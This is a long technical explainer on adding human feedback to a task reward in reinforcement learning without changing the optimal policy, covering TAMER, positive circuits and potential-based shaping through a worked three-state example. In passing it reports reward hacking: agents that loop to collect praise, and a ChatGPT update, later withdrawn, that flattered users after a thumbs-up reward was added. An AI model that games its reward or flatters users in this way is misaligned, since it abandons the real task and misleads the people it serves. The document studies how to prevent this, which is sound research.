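# Adding human reward to a task reward without changing the optimal policy

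## The two rewards and the behaviour they are meant to produce

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from numerical rewards. Everything the agent acts on is called the environment. A designer normally writes the reward before training begins, as a rule that scores the agent's success, such as a point for winning a game or a penalty for each second a robot takes to finish. These rewards often give the agent little to learn from for long stretches. One remedy is to have a person watch the agent and signal approval or disapproval, and to train the agent on the sum of this signal and the task reward. Adding extra reward to a task's own reward is called reward shaping. The risk is that the agent learns behaviour that earns a high total reward but fails at the task, so much of the theory concerns when the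 extra reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

### States, actions and values

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

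A small example MDP has three states, A, B and G. From A, the agent can wait there or go to B. From B, it can go back to A or to G, the goal. Going to G gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, so G is a terminal state. Every other action gives 0. Actions in this example always succeed, though in general their outcomes can depend on chance.

The agent's objective is the return, the total of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

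return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In the example, γ = 0.9, so a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it arrives one step later and as 8.1 if it arrives two steps later. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), discounting is used to keep the total finite when the interaction never ends and to favour reaching a goal sooner. Discounting also amounts to assuming that the interaction has a chance of 1 − γ, here one in ten, of ending at each step.

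A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows the policy. An agent that always waits at A earns 0, as does one that moves back and forth between A and B for ever. An agent that goes from A to B and then to G earns 0 on its first move and 10 on its second, so the value of A under that policy is 9.

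The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the gain or loss in expected return from taking action a now instead of following the policy.

An optimal policy earns the highest expected return from every state. Several policies may tie for this, but they then share the same values, written V* and Q*. Those values satisfy Bellman's optimality equation, which for moves without chance reads

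V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γV*(next state) ].

In words, a state's value is the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted next-state value that any available action gives. Value iteration, one way to solve the equation, starts with a value of 0 for every state and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. In the example, the first pass gives B a value of 10, from the reward for going to G, and leaves A at 0. The second pass gives A a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. A third pass changes nothing, so the final values are 9 at A, 10 at B, and 0 at G, where nothing more can happen, and the action values follow from these.

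| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Optimal action value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wait | A | 0 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | −0.9 |
| A | go to B | B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 |
| B | go back | A | 0 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | −1.9 |
| B | go to G | G | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The only optimal policy is to go to B and then to G. Going back from B is still worth 8.1, because an agent that does this once can still reach the goal two steps late. An added reward preserves the optimal policy only if it does not close the gaps of 0.9 at A and 1.9 at B.

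The discount factor is part of the task. With γ = 1, waiting at A would have the same value as going to B, since delay would not reduce the return. With γ = 0, both actions would have a value of 0, because only the next reward would count.

### Task reward and human reward

The rewards in the table are a task reward, written R, which is fixed before training and defines success. It is also called the environment reward or MDP reward. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) uses chess to show its main weakness. A typical chess reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move that does not end the game. This signal is sparse, because nearly every move earns 0, and delayed, because an early blunder is not penalized until the game ends. The three-state task has the same problem. At A the agent receives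 0 whichever action it takes, and it can learn that B is worth reaching only after it has reached G by chance.

Yet Knox and Stone also call the task reward "flawless by definition". The task reward and the transitions together determine which policies are optimal, so the formal problem contains no standard by which the reward could be wrong. But a designer can still write a task reward that rewards the wrong behaviour, and Murphy discusses the results under reward hacking. Any method that preserves the optimal policy of such a reward will also preserve the designer's mistake.

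Human reward, written H, is the numerical feedback a person gives on the agent's behaviour, or a model that predicts this feedback. A person watching the agent has some idea of where its behaviour leads, so they can approve of the move from A to B even though the task gives no reward for it. The feedback is delayed only by the second or so it takes to judge the move and press a button. The signal is therefore rich in information, but it is flawed because, according to the 2010 paper, people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards.

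Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, liken human reward to a noisy action value. Bahrpeyma's review (2026), *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reports a different finding from MacGlashan and colleagues in 2017: trainers tend to reward improvement on the agent's current level of skill, which makes their feedback more like an advantage. The two accounts differ on the baseline, and the second implies that H will drift as the agent improves. In both, H already includes the person's estimate of the future, whereas a task reward covers a single step. This difference is easy to miss because both signals reach the agent as plain numbers.

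### Learning from button presses alone

TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), the best-known system built around human reward, does not use the task reward. Knox and Stone introduced it in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to praise it or another to criticise it. The agent uses these key presses to learn a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts how much reward the trainer would give for action a in state s.

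At each time step, the program collects any human signal given since the last step. If there is one, it adjusts the model to reduce the difference between the model's prediction and the signal. If the trainer pressed no key, it leaves the model unchanged, because the trainer may have just looked away, or been satisfied and left. It then reads the current state and takes the action with the highest predicted human reward.

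In fast tasks, a person cannot react to each action separately. In one test task, where the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, Knox and Stone assumed that a key press referred to something that happened between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. They therefore divided the credit among the time steps in that window according to the probability that each was the target.

Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, TAMER does not add up human reward over future steps. The trainer is assumed to have already judged the long-term effects, so the agent picks the action it predicts the trainer would like best now. Only the order of the predictions matters for this choice. If Ĥ(A, go to B) is greater than Ĥ(A, wait), the agent goes to B, whether the difference is 0.01 or 100. Once someone adds Ĥ to a task reward and the agent sums the result over many steps, the size of the predictions matters too.

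For the experiments nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained agents for Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to climb one. At least a quarter of the trainers in each group could not program. The researchers scored the agents by the task reward, which the agents themselves never received. In Tetris, after two practice runs by each trainer, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. The best rival method in the comparison eventually cleared 586,103, but it needed 3,000 games and showed no learning in the first 500. (The rival Tetris figures come from earlier publications, so this was not a side-by-side trial.)

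The Mountain Car comparison was tighter. Knox and Stone ran Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the same kind of function approximator. TAMER agents did better on average than a version of Sarsa tuned for quick learning. They also did better than a version tuned over twenty episodes, but only for the first five episodes; after that the two were about level. Results varied a good deal by trainer. Agents with the five best trainers beat both versions of Sarsa, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned over twenty episodes.

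Later systems also trained a model to stand in for the person. GUIDE fits a reward model to real-time human scores so that training can continue after the person leaves. Its successor, *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), converts the scores into comparisons between moments close together in time, because people's criteria shift over a session.

### Why combine them, and what could go wrong

The pattern in these results, a quick start followed by a plateau, is what one would expect from a signal that is rich but flawed. An agent that learns from the task reward has the opposite profile: slow at first, often better in the end. Hence the proposal in the 2010 paper to use both. The most direct way is to train the agent on the combined reward

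R + wH,

where the weight w sets how much the person's feedback counts. (Knox and Stone tried seven other ways as well.) The combination makes sense only where a task reward exists, and many systems that learn from people assume that none does. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a recent exception, in which the agent already has an environment reward and people give feedback only on the state–action pairs where it is most uncertain.

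For Knox and Stone in 2012, only the task reward specifies optimal behaviour, and the model of human reward "provides guidance but not an objective". Bahrpeyma describes reward shaping in general the same way, with the agent trained on the sum and evaluated on R alone. But once the rewards are added together, a learning algorithm cannot separate the guidance from the objective. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball. It may learn to touch the ball, move away and touch it again, without ever trying to win.

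A human reward is admissible at a given weight when every policy that is optimal for the combined reward is also optimal for the task reward. Not every policy that is optimal for the task has to remain optimal for the combined reward. If a task has two equally good routes to the goal, human reward may favour one of them, but it must not make a worse route as good as the best. The definition specifies a weight because feedback that is harmless at a low weight can be harmful at a higher one. Admissibility concerns only which policies are optimal, so an admissible human reward may still be useless, or even slow the agent down.

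Admissibility has two strengths, and the three-state task shows the difference. Suppose w = 1 and the human reward is 2 for the action "go to G" in state B and 0 for everything else. The agent can collect this reward only once because the action ends the episode. Going to G is now worth 12, and going from A to B is worth 10.8. Waiting at A and going back from B are each worth 0.9 × 10.8 = 9.72. The best policy is unchanged, so this human reward is admissible for this task.

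Now suppose that someone swaps the effects of the two actions at B, so that the action labelled "go to G" takes the agent to A, and the one labelled "go back" takes it to G and earns the 10. The human reward stays the same, as it would if it came from a model like Ĥ, trained earlier on states and action labels. An agent that moves back and forth between A and B forever now collects 2 on every second step. Starting from B, the discounted total is 2 / (1 − 0.81), or about 10.5, while finishing the task is worth 10, so the optimal policy for the combined reward never reaches the goal.

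A human reward can be safe for one known task and unsafe for another that differs only in its transitions. The weaker form of admissibility requires safety in a single task whose transitions and task reward are fixed. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. The stronger form requires safety in every task, whatever its transitions. Far fewer rewards satisfy it, but people often use reinforcement learning because the transitions are unknown, and then they have no known task to check the reward against. According to Bahrpeyma, the only form of added reward that is safe in this stronger sense is a discounted difference of potentials, which are numbers assigned to the states.

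## Adding human reward directly as a weighted sum

A designer has to decide what the human reward H is for before choosing its weight w in R + wH. If H only guides the agent towards a goal that the task reward R already defines, w must be small enough that H doesn't make the optimal policy worse. But w must be large enough to change the optimal policy if H is part of the goal and is meant to correct R.

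### Guidance, or part of the goal

Most work on reward shaping treats human reward as guidance. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe two arrangements. In one, a person watches the agent and supplies the whole reward, as in TAMER. In the other, a person alters the rewards from the environment's fixed reward function before they reach the agent. In their framework, as in the accounts of shaping described earlier, only the environment's own rewards measure success.

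Adding human reward without changing the optimal policy is the safer choice when the task reward is right. A person's mistakes may then slow training, but they do no lasting harm.

The same protection is a drawback if the task reward is wrong. Suppose G in the three-state task is a room the agent should stay out of, and the designer gave it the reward of 10 by mistake. Someone notices and gives −1 whenever the agent goes to G. From B, going to G is now worth 10 − w and staying out is worth 0, so the agent stays out only if w is greater than 10. At w = 5 it still goes in, for a return of 5 instead of 10.

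Treating human reward as part of the goal also means that the task reward alone no longer measures success. Someone has to decide how much task performance to give up for more approval, and the weight expresses that decision. The Chinese company DeepSeek made such a trade when it trained its language model R1, which it described in a 2025 report. One part of the reward checked whether the model's answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding were correct. Because the model often mixed languages in its written reasoning, DeepSeek added a second part, the proportion of words in the intended language, and summed the two directly. DeepSeek reported that this slightly lowered the model's performance, but kept it because it matched what people prefer to read. The second part was a rule that stood in for human preference. In a later stage, DeepSeek used learned models of human preference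 for general requests, alongside the correctness checks for reasoning problems.

The rest of this section takes human reward as guidance.

### What the weight does

The weight w sets how much human reward counts relative to task reward. At w = 2, one unit of human reward counts as much as two units of task reward. At w = 0, the agent ignores human reward. As w grows, the policy that maximizes the sum moves towards the one that collects the most human reward, regardless of how well that policy performs the task.

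The effect of a weight depends on the scales of R and H. If a designer multiplies every task reward by ten, a weight of 2 has the influence that 0.2 had before. The scale of human reward is even harder to determine. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) gave trainers two keys, which gave rewards of +1 and −1, and told them that pressing faster made the feedback stronger, but didn't tell them the numbers. A trainer who taps the key twice for each good move gives twice as much reward as one who taps once, so a weight that is safe with one trainer may be too high with another.

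Adding a reward signal also reduces the relative influence of the existing ones, even if their weights stay the same. In May 2025, OpenAI described a case in which it had withdrawn a ChatGPT update that flattered users. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. That main signal was not a simple check of right answers, but adding human reward reduces the relative influence of a task reward in the same way.

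Another way to write the sum is (1 − w)R + wH, with w between 0 and 1. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy as it was, a familiar fact that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, take as their starting point. Dividing this version by 1 − w therefore changes nothing that matters for the optimum, and it gives

R + [w / (1 − w)] H.

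So a weight of 0.5 here is equivalent to a weight of 1 in the plain sum, 0.75 to 3, and 0.9 to 9. Small changes in w have a large effect near w = 1, where the task reward vanishes. The two versions also differ in the absolute size of the rewards, so a learning algorithm with a fixed step size may train differently on them even though the best policy is the same. From here on, w means the weight in R + wH unless otherwise stated.

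### How praise can make circling pay

In the original three-state task, with G as the proper goal, suppose a person gives +1 for every move from A to B and 0 for everything else. This praise is sensible because moving to B is the right action at A, but the person gives it every time, even when the agent has just come back from B.

An agent that starts at A and finishes the task collects the praise once and then the 10, for a return of w + 0.9 × 10, or w + 9. An agent that circles between A and B collects the praise on every second step and never reaches G:

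w + 0.81w + 0.81²w + … = w / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26w.

| Weight | Return from finishing | Return from circling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.26 |
| 2 | 11 | 10.53 |
| 3 | 12 | 15.79 |

Circling gives a higher return once 5.26w exceeds w + 9, or when w is greater than about 2.11. (In the version with 1 − w, the threshold is about 0.68.) The advantages worked out earlier give the same figure. Going back from B instead of going to G lowers the task return by 1.9, but it lets the agent collect the praise one step later, which is worth 0.9w now. Going back is therefore better if 0.9w is greater than 1.9, which again requires w to exceed about 2.11. If one lap is worthwhile, every further lap is too, because the agent returns to B and faces the same choice.

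The switch is therefore abrupt. At a weight of 2.1 the best policy finishes in two moves, and at 2.12 it never finishes. A designer who raises the weight gradually can't tell from the optimal policy that the limit is near.

The limit also depends heavily on the discount factor. For a general γ, going back pays when

w > 10(1 − γ²) / γ.

The limit is 15 at γ = 0.5, 5.83 at 0.75, and about 0.2 at 0.99. With no discounting, any positive weight makes circling better. The less an agent discounts the future, the more endless small praise is worth compared with a single large reward.

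Praise for every action can have the same effect as praise for one particular loop. Suppose an encouraging trainer gives +1 for every action, including the last. This feedback contains no information about which action is better. An agent that never finishes now earns w on each step forever, for a discounted total of 10w. Going to G from B earns 10 + w, so never finishing is better once w is greater than 1.11, about half the earlier limit. General approval is harmful here because the agent stops receiving it when the episode ends.

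These calculations are easy because the task has only three states and we know where each action leads. Later sections give a general test for whether a weight is safe and cover weights that shrink during training.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) encountered the same problem on a much harder task. Their agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal a kilometre away.

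In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), Randløv (1998) explains how an agent learned to balance a bicycle. At each step, the agent received the bicycle's lean, how the lean was changing, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. The only feedback was a punishment for falling over, and the agent fell about 500 times on average before it learned to balance.

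Punishing falls does not teach the agent where to ride, so for the second half of the problem Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for driving towards the goal. At first, they did not punish it for driving away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a talk on the paper of that name, quotes their report that the bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Each circle took the bicycle some 40 to 100 metres closer to a distant goal, which earned the agent a bonus, and then the same distance back, which carried no penalty. Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward function encouraged this behaviour.

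A program gave the bonus, but a person who clapped whenever the bicycle pointed the right way, and kept quiet otherwise, would give the same bonus as human reward.

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four states with a goal at the end. Each move along the row has a reward of −1, the move into the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step forward raises the reward for that step to 2. A step forward and a step back then yield 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can always increase its total by repeating the loop once more before finishing, however large the reward at the goal. A bonus of less than 2 would do no harm in this task, because the two moves in a loop carry a combined penalty of 2. A task reward with a penalty for each step therefore gives some protection against loops, until the bonus from a loop exceeds the penalty for its steps.

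Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives a different account of the bicycle story, in which the bonus for balancing grows until it outweighs the reward for reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm's own account suggests that the problem was the bonus for direction. The failure Parr describes could still happen, since an agent that receives a steady reward for staying upright may avoid a risky turn towards the goal. Parr adds that a designer could in principle prevent this by adjusting the relative scales of the two rewards, but that doing so is "tricky in practice".

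### What people do when they hold the reward button

Whether such loops matter for live feedback depends on what rewards people give. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) studied this with Sophie, a simulated robot that learned to bake a cake in a virtual kitchen. Untrained people gave Sophie reward while it worked, and the learning algorithm added this to the reward from the environment. Earlier systems had also let a human trainer control the reward, assuming that human reward is compatible with ordinary reward. The study tested this assumption.

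The assumption did not hold well in three respects. People used the reward to encourage what they wanted the robot to do next, as well as to judge what it had just done. They gave more positive than negative feedback. They also changed how they gave feedback as they formed an idea of how the robot learned.

Each of these causes problems when human reward is added to the task reward. Suppose the agent in the three-state task has just waited at A, and a person gives +1 to encourage a move to B. An ordinary learning algorithm credits the reward to the waiting. A person who changes strategy halfway through also changes the function the agent is trying to maximise. The project's summary, MIT Media Lab's *Sophie’s Kitchen*, recommends that the robot show what it is about to do, for instance by where it looks, so that the person can understand it more accurately.

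Human trainers have a large bias toward positive reward. Knox and Stone revisited a fuller analysis that Thomaz and Breazeal published in 2008, which used an agent with a discount factor of 0.75. In the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst, 16 of 18 people gave more positive than negative rewards, and across all sessions 69.8% of rewards were positive. Knox and Stone also checked 46 of their own trainers from Tetris and Mountain Car. All but one gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the exception gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave more positive reward than negative.

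### Experiments with discounting and episodes

Knox and Stone studied how this bias affects an agent that adds up human reward over time, and reported six experiments in a 2015 journal article. The agents learned from human reward alone, so the results concern only the H in R + wH.

The researchers call a loop of behaviour a positive circuit if going round it once earns a positive total reward. With a discount factor of γ = 1, an agent that can repeat such a loop for ever earns unlimited reward, so it can earn more by looping than from any finite reward at the goal. They suspected that this was why systems that learned from people had mostly used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, and TAMER in effect used 0, whereas programmed rewards rarely come with one below 0.9.

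For the first test, Knox and Stone took 19 models of human reward from the earlier Mountain Car study and trained an agent on each at fifteen different discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, in which the car never reached the top within the 400-step limit. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the models led to the same result. The agents were still learning, because with every model they collected more predicted human reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched the agents from five of the models at γ = 1, and all five went round in circuits.

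The trainers had originally taught agents that maximized only the next reward, and might have behaved differently with agents that planned ahead, so in the second experiment people trained the agent live at the discount factor under test. People recruited online had to teach a simulated robot to find water as fast as possible in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route from start to goal took 19 moves. The new algorithm, VI-TAMER, kept a TAMER model of the trainer's reward and ran value iteration on it about forty times per move. The agent therefore came close to the best policy for whatever the trainer was rewarding, so a failure could be attributed to the objective rather than to slow learning.

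After the researchers removed unusable sessions, 42 trainers remained, with 7 to 10 at each of five discount factors (γ). Success fell as γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 in how many agents reached the goal five times was highly significant (p = 0.0006). The difference between 0 and 0.9 was smaller but still significant, while the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. Because the groups were small, the trend is more certain than any single success rate.

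The grid was small enough to check every loop, and 35 of the 42 reward models (83.3%) had at least one positive circuit. Trainers tried to adapt, and at discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than reward. A trainer whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9 complained that only the punishment key had any effect. Yet half of the trainers who gave more punishment than reward overall still created a positive circuit. Such circuits are hard to avoid by intuition, since a trainer would have to keep the total reward around every possible loop at or below zero.

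### Making the goal a way back to the start

The only change in the third experiment was that the agent returned to the start when it reached the goal, instead of entering a terminal state. This made the task continuing rather than episodic, so the agent could still receive praise after reaching the goal.

The three-state task shows why this helps. If going to G gives a reward of 10 and returns the agent to A, an agent that finishes receives w + 9 every two steps, for a total of (w + 9) / 0.19. An agent that circles still receives a total of w / 0.19, so finishing is now better at any weight. The trainer who praises every action also does no harm, because each policy gets the same extra 10w.

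Among the 107 trainers left after filtering, success rates in the grid were high for every discount factor below 1 and did not clearly differ. The group at 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful case of an agent learning from live human reward while giving substantial weight to rewards far in the future.

Those agents had also learned something about the goal. The researchers started the successful ones from ten cells off the best route, some of which they might never have visited. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the goal from all ten. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only one agent at γ = 0.9 and one at γ = 1 did so, and none did at lower values. An agent that follows only the next expected reward learns a single route and gets stuck if that route is blocked.

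The result depended on the small grid, though. In larger tasks no agent can update every state forty times per move, and most algorithms concentrate on states near the agent. Knox and Stone imitated this in a fourth experiment with an agent that planned by searching ahead from its current position. Even in the continuing version, the median agent took 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 with VI-TAMER. They again attribute this to positive feedback, which raised the values of the states the agent updated most above the starting value of 0 that untried states still had, so the agent stayed among the states it knew.

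A fifth experiment reran the Mountain Car models as a continuing task. The agents did better than in the episodic version at every discount factor from 0.3 up, with a difference of about 153 steps per episode at 0.99. Their performance still fell steadily as the discount factor rose above 0.7.

The last experiment added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. Without the pit, trainers in the episodic task could punish everything, and the agent would head for the goal to end the episode as soon as it could. With the pit there, the quickest way to end the episode was to fall in. VI-TAMER in a continuing task again did best, but in the episodic version the weaker planner reached the goal ten times more often than VI-TAMER (p = 0.0365). Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was less able to find the positive circuits that would have kept it from the goal. If they are right, good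 early results from a weak learner are poor evidence that a reward is safe, since a stronger learner may find those circuits.

For systems that learn only from people, Knox and Stone recommend either heavy discounting or a continuing task, and they preferred heavy discounting for practical use at the time. Neither is easy to apply to R + wH. Both rewards share one discount factor, and a sparse task reward needs a high one for a distant success to influence early moves. Lowering the discount factor changes the task. Making the task continuing by sending the agent back to the start also changes it, because a small reward that the agent can collect often can become better than a larger one that takes longer to reach. To keep the task as written, a designer has to change the human reward instead, so that going round a loop no longer earns anything.

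## Why a difference of potentials leaves the optimal policy unchanged

In the three-state task, praise for moving from A to B made circling worthwhile because the agent could collect it again on every lap. One repair is to take the praise back whenever the agent leaves B. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a general version of this repair preserves the optimal policy of every task, and that no other kind of added reward does.

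The repair needs a potential, Φ, which is a number attached to each state that says how promising someone thinks the state is. The extra reward for a move is the discounted potential of the state the agent enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

The agent then learns from R + wF, where F replaces the human reward H. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) explain in *Calculus on MDPs* that the term "potential" comes from physics. The energy needed to lift a weight up a hill depends on the heights of the two end points, not on the path, so carrying the weight round in a loop gains no energy.

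### The theorem and the worked example

The theorem covers tasks with a finite number of states and actions, in which the reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state. As Klassen states it, a policy is optimal for R + F exactly when it is optimal for R. This is more than admissibility requires, because all policies tied for optimal under the task reward stay optimal.

The theorem holds without further conditions when γ is below 1. If γ = 1, every policy must eventually reach a final state that the agent cannot leave and that gives no more reward. The three-state task does not meet this condition, since an agent can wait at A forever, but the condition does not apply because the task's discount factor is 0.9.

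Suppose Φ(B) = 1, the other potentials are 0, and w = 3.

| Move | Task reward | 3F | Combined reward | Value under R | Value under R + 3F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| A to B | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 9 | 9 |
| B to A | 0 | −3 | −3 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| B to G | 10 | −3 | 7 | 10 | 7 |

Going on from B is now worth 7 and going back is worth 5.1, so the gap is still 1.9. An agent that starts a lap at A collects 2.7 and then loses 3 one step later. Discounted to the start of the lap, that loss is also 2.7, so the lap gains nothing. With plain praise at the same weight, circling from A was worth 15.79, while finishing was worth only 12.

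The agent receives −3 for moving from B to G, even though this is the correct move and no sensible trainer would punish it. The same penalty applies if the agent goes back, so it cannot affect the agent's choice at B.

The γ in F must be the agent's own discount factor. Parr notes that people sometimes leave it out. If they do, the move from A to B earns 3 instead of 2.7, and each lap from A gives a small net gain. Circling then becomes the best policy at weights above about 21.1, ten times the limit for plain praise, so the mistake is easy to miss at low weights.

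### Adding up the extra reward along a path

The first proof follows the agent along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … and adds up the discounted extra rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The γ²Φ(s₂) terms cancel in the same way, and so on down the line. After T steps only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

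As T grows, the first term goes to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, as they must be when there are finitely many states. The extra reward therefore changes the return by −Φ(s₀), or by −wΦ(s₀) if it is multiplied by a weight w. If the episode ends, the potential of the final state also matters, as the later section on real training explains.

The agent's policy does not affect where it starts, so every policy's return from a given state shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds even when transitions are random, because the shift is the same on every path the agent might take. It also holds wherever each action leads, so a designer can rely on it without knowing the transitions.

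Without discounting, a loop never earns any extra reward. Klassen fixes the row-of-states version of the bicycle problem with potentials that rise by 3 from each state to the next. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now earns −4, so the loop totals −2, the same as with no bonus.

Bahrpeyma points out that the claim is too strong when rewards are discounted. If Φ(B) = −1 and w = 1, an agent that leaves B for A gains 1 and loses 0.9 when it returns one step later, which discounting reduces to 0.81. The lap from B is therefore worth 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and resembles the positive circuits that Knox and Stone found, but circling has no advantage over going straight to G. An agent that goes straight to G receives 1 at once, while one that circles forever receives 0.19 on the first lap, 0.19 × 0.81 on the second, and so on, which also adds up to 1.

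### The same result from Bellman's equation

The second proof gives the effect on action values, which many learning algorithms estimate. Bellman's equation for the task reward, with E for the average over possible next states s′, is

Q*(s, a) = E[ R + γ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ].

Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, add γΦ(s′) and also subtract it inside the maximum. The two cancel, because Φ(s′) is the same whichever action a′ the agent takes next:

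Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ].

The first three terms in the large bracket are R + F. The quantity Q* − Φ appears on the left and again inside the maximum, so it satisfies Bellman's equation for the combined reward. With γ below 1 that equation has only one solution, and therefore

Q′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s),

where Q′ is the optimal action value for the combined reward. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) calls Φ(s) the bias term. Because it doesn't depend on the action, the best action in each state stays the best. Subtracting 3 from both values at B, as in the table, changes neither their order nor their difference.

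The state's value also falls by Φ(s), so every advantage is unchanged. Klassen adds that the same identities hold for any policy, optimal or not. If an agent stops training when its combined return is within 0.1 of the best from every state, its task return is also within 0.1 of the best from every state. This matters in practice because few agents reach the exact optimum.

The identity also implies that the most helpful potential is the optimal value of each state, though knowing those values requires solving the task first. With this potential, the new optimal values are all 0. In the three-state task with w = 1, Φ(A) = 9, Φ(B) = 10 and Φ(G) = 0. Waiting at A then has an immediate combined reward of −0.9, going back from B has −1.9, and both correct moves have 0. These numbers are the advantages from the first section. The agent no longer has to look ahead, because the immediate reward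 already measures how much value each mistake loses. Parr makes the same point about value iteration, which starts from 0 and would have nothing left to compute.

### Why no other form is always safe

If F is not a difference of potentials, there are transitions and a task reward R for which no policy that is optimal for R + F is optimal for R. This is the other half of the theorem, and *Robusta* (2021), a paper on an unrelated machine-learning problem, reprints it in an appendix. The abstract of the 1999 paper states that such a reward "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made".

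To sketch the reason, suppose the discounted total of a reward F from each state s is the same for every possible future. Call this total c(s). A move from s to s′ gives F now and c(s′) one step later, so c(s) = F + γc(s′). Setting Φ(s) = −c(s) gives F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Any reward whose discounted total depends only on the starting state is therefore a difference of potentials.

So if F does not have that form, some state has two futures with different totals of F. In the simple case where the agent can freely choose among the possible moves, suppose the task reward is R = −½F. The best policy for this task collects as little F as possible, while the best policy for the combined reward, R + F = ½F, collects as much F as possible. The smallest and largest possible totals differ from at least one state, so no policy is optimal for both rewards.

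Suppose w = 1 and the human gives praise of +1 for moving from A to B. B is mildly unpleasant, so the task reward is −½ for each move there, and G is worth nothing. With the task reward alone, an agent at A should stay there. With the praise added, each move from A to B earns +½, and the best policy is to circle forever.

Under the clause, every such reward changes the optimal policy in some task, but not necessarily in the task at hand. The same praise at w = 1 leaves the optimal policy unchanged in the original three-state task, where the limit was about 2.11.

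The 1999 proof assumes that any state could follow any other, so its counterexamples may be unrealistic, such as a robot that jumps across the room. Jenner and colleagues removed most of this assumption by considering a designer who knows that certain moves are impossible, for instance that a robot on a grid can only reach neighbouring squares. They proved that potentials are still the only safe form, as long as some permitted version of the task lets the agent control which of its possible next states it reaches.

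The three-state task meets their condition, and each of its actions has a single known result. So even complete knowledge of the transitions would not make plain praise safe for every task reward. The praise is safe at w = 1 because the designer also knows R, under which turning back from B loses 1.9.

### Constant and changing weights

A constant weight needs no limit, because it only rescales the potential:

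wF = γ[wΦ(s′)] − [wΦ(s)].

This is the extra reward for the potential wΦ, so the theorem applies at any weight, even a negative one. At w = 1,000 in the example, going on from B is worth −990 and going back is worth −991.9, so the gap is still 1.9. The optimal policy is the same, but an agent that estimates these values from noisy experience will have more trouble telling them apart.

If the weight changes at every step, the terms no longer cancel. Write w(t) for the weight at step t. The agent enters state s_t at the end of step t − 1 and is paid γᵗw(t − 1)Φ(s_t), counted from the start. It leaves during step t and pays γᵗw(t)Φ(s_t). Adding up all the steps gives

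−w(0)Φ(s₀) + Σ γᵗ [w(t − 1) − w(t)] Φ(s_t), summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

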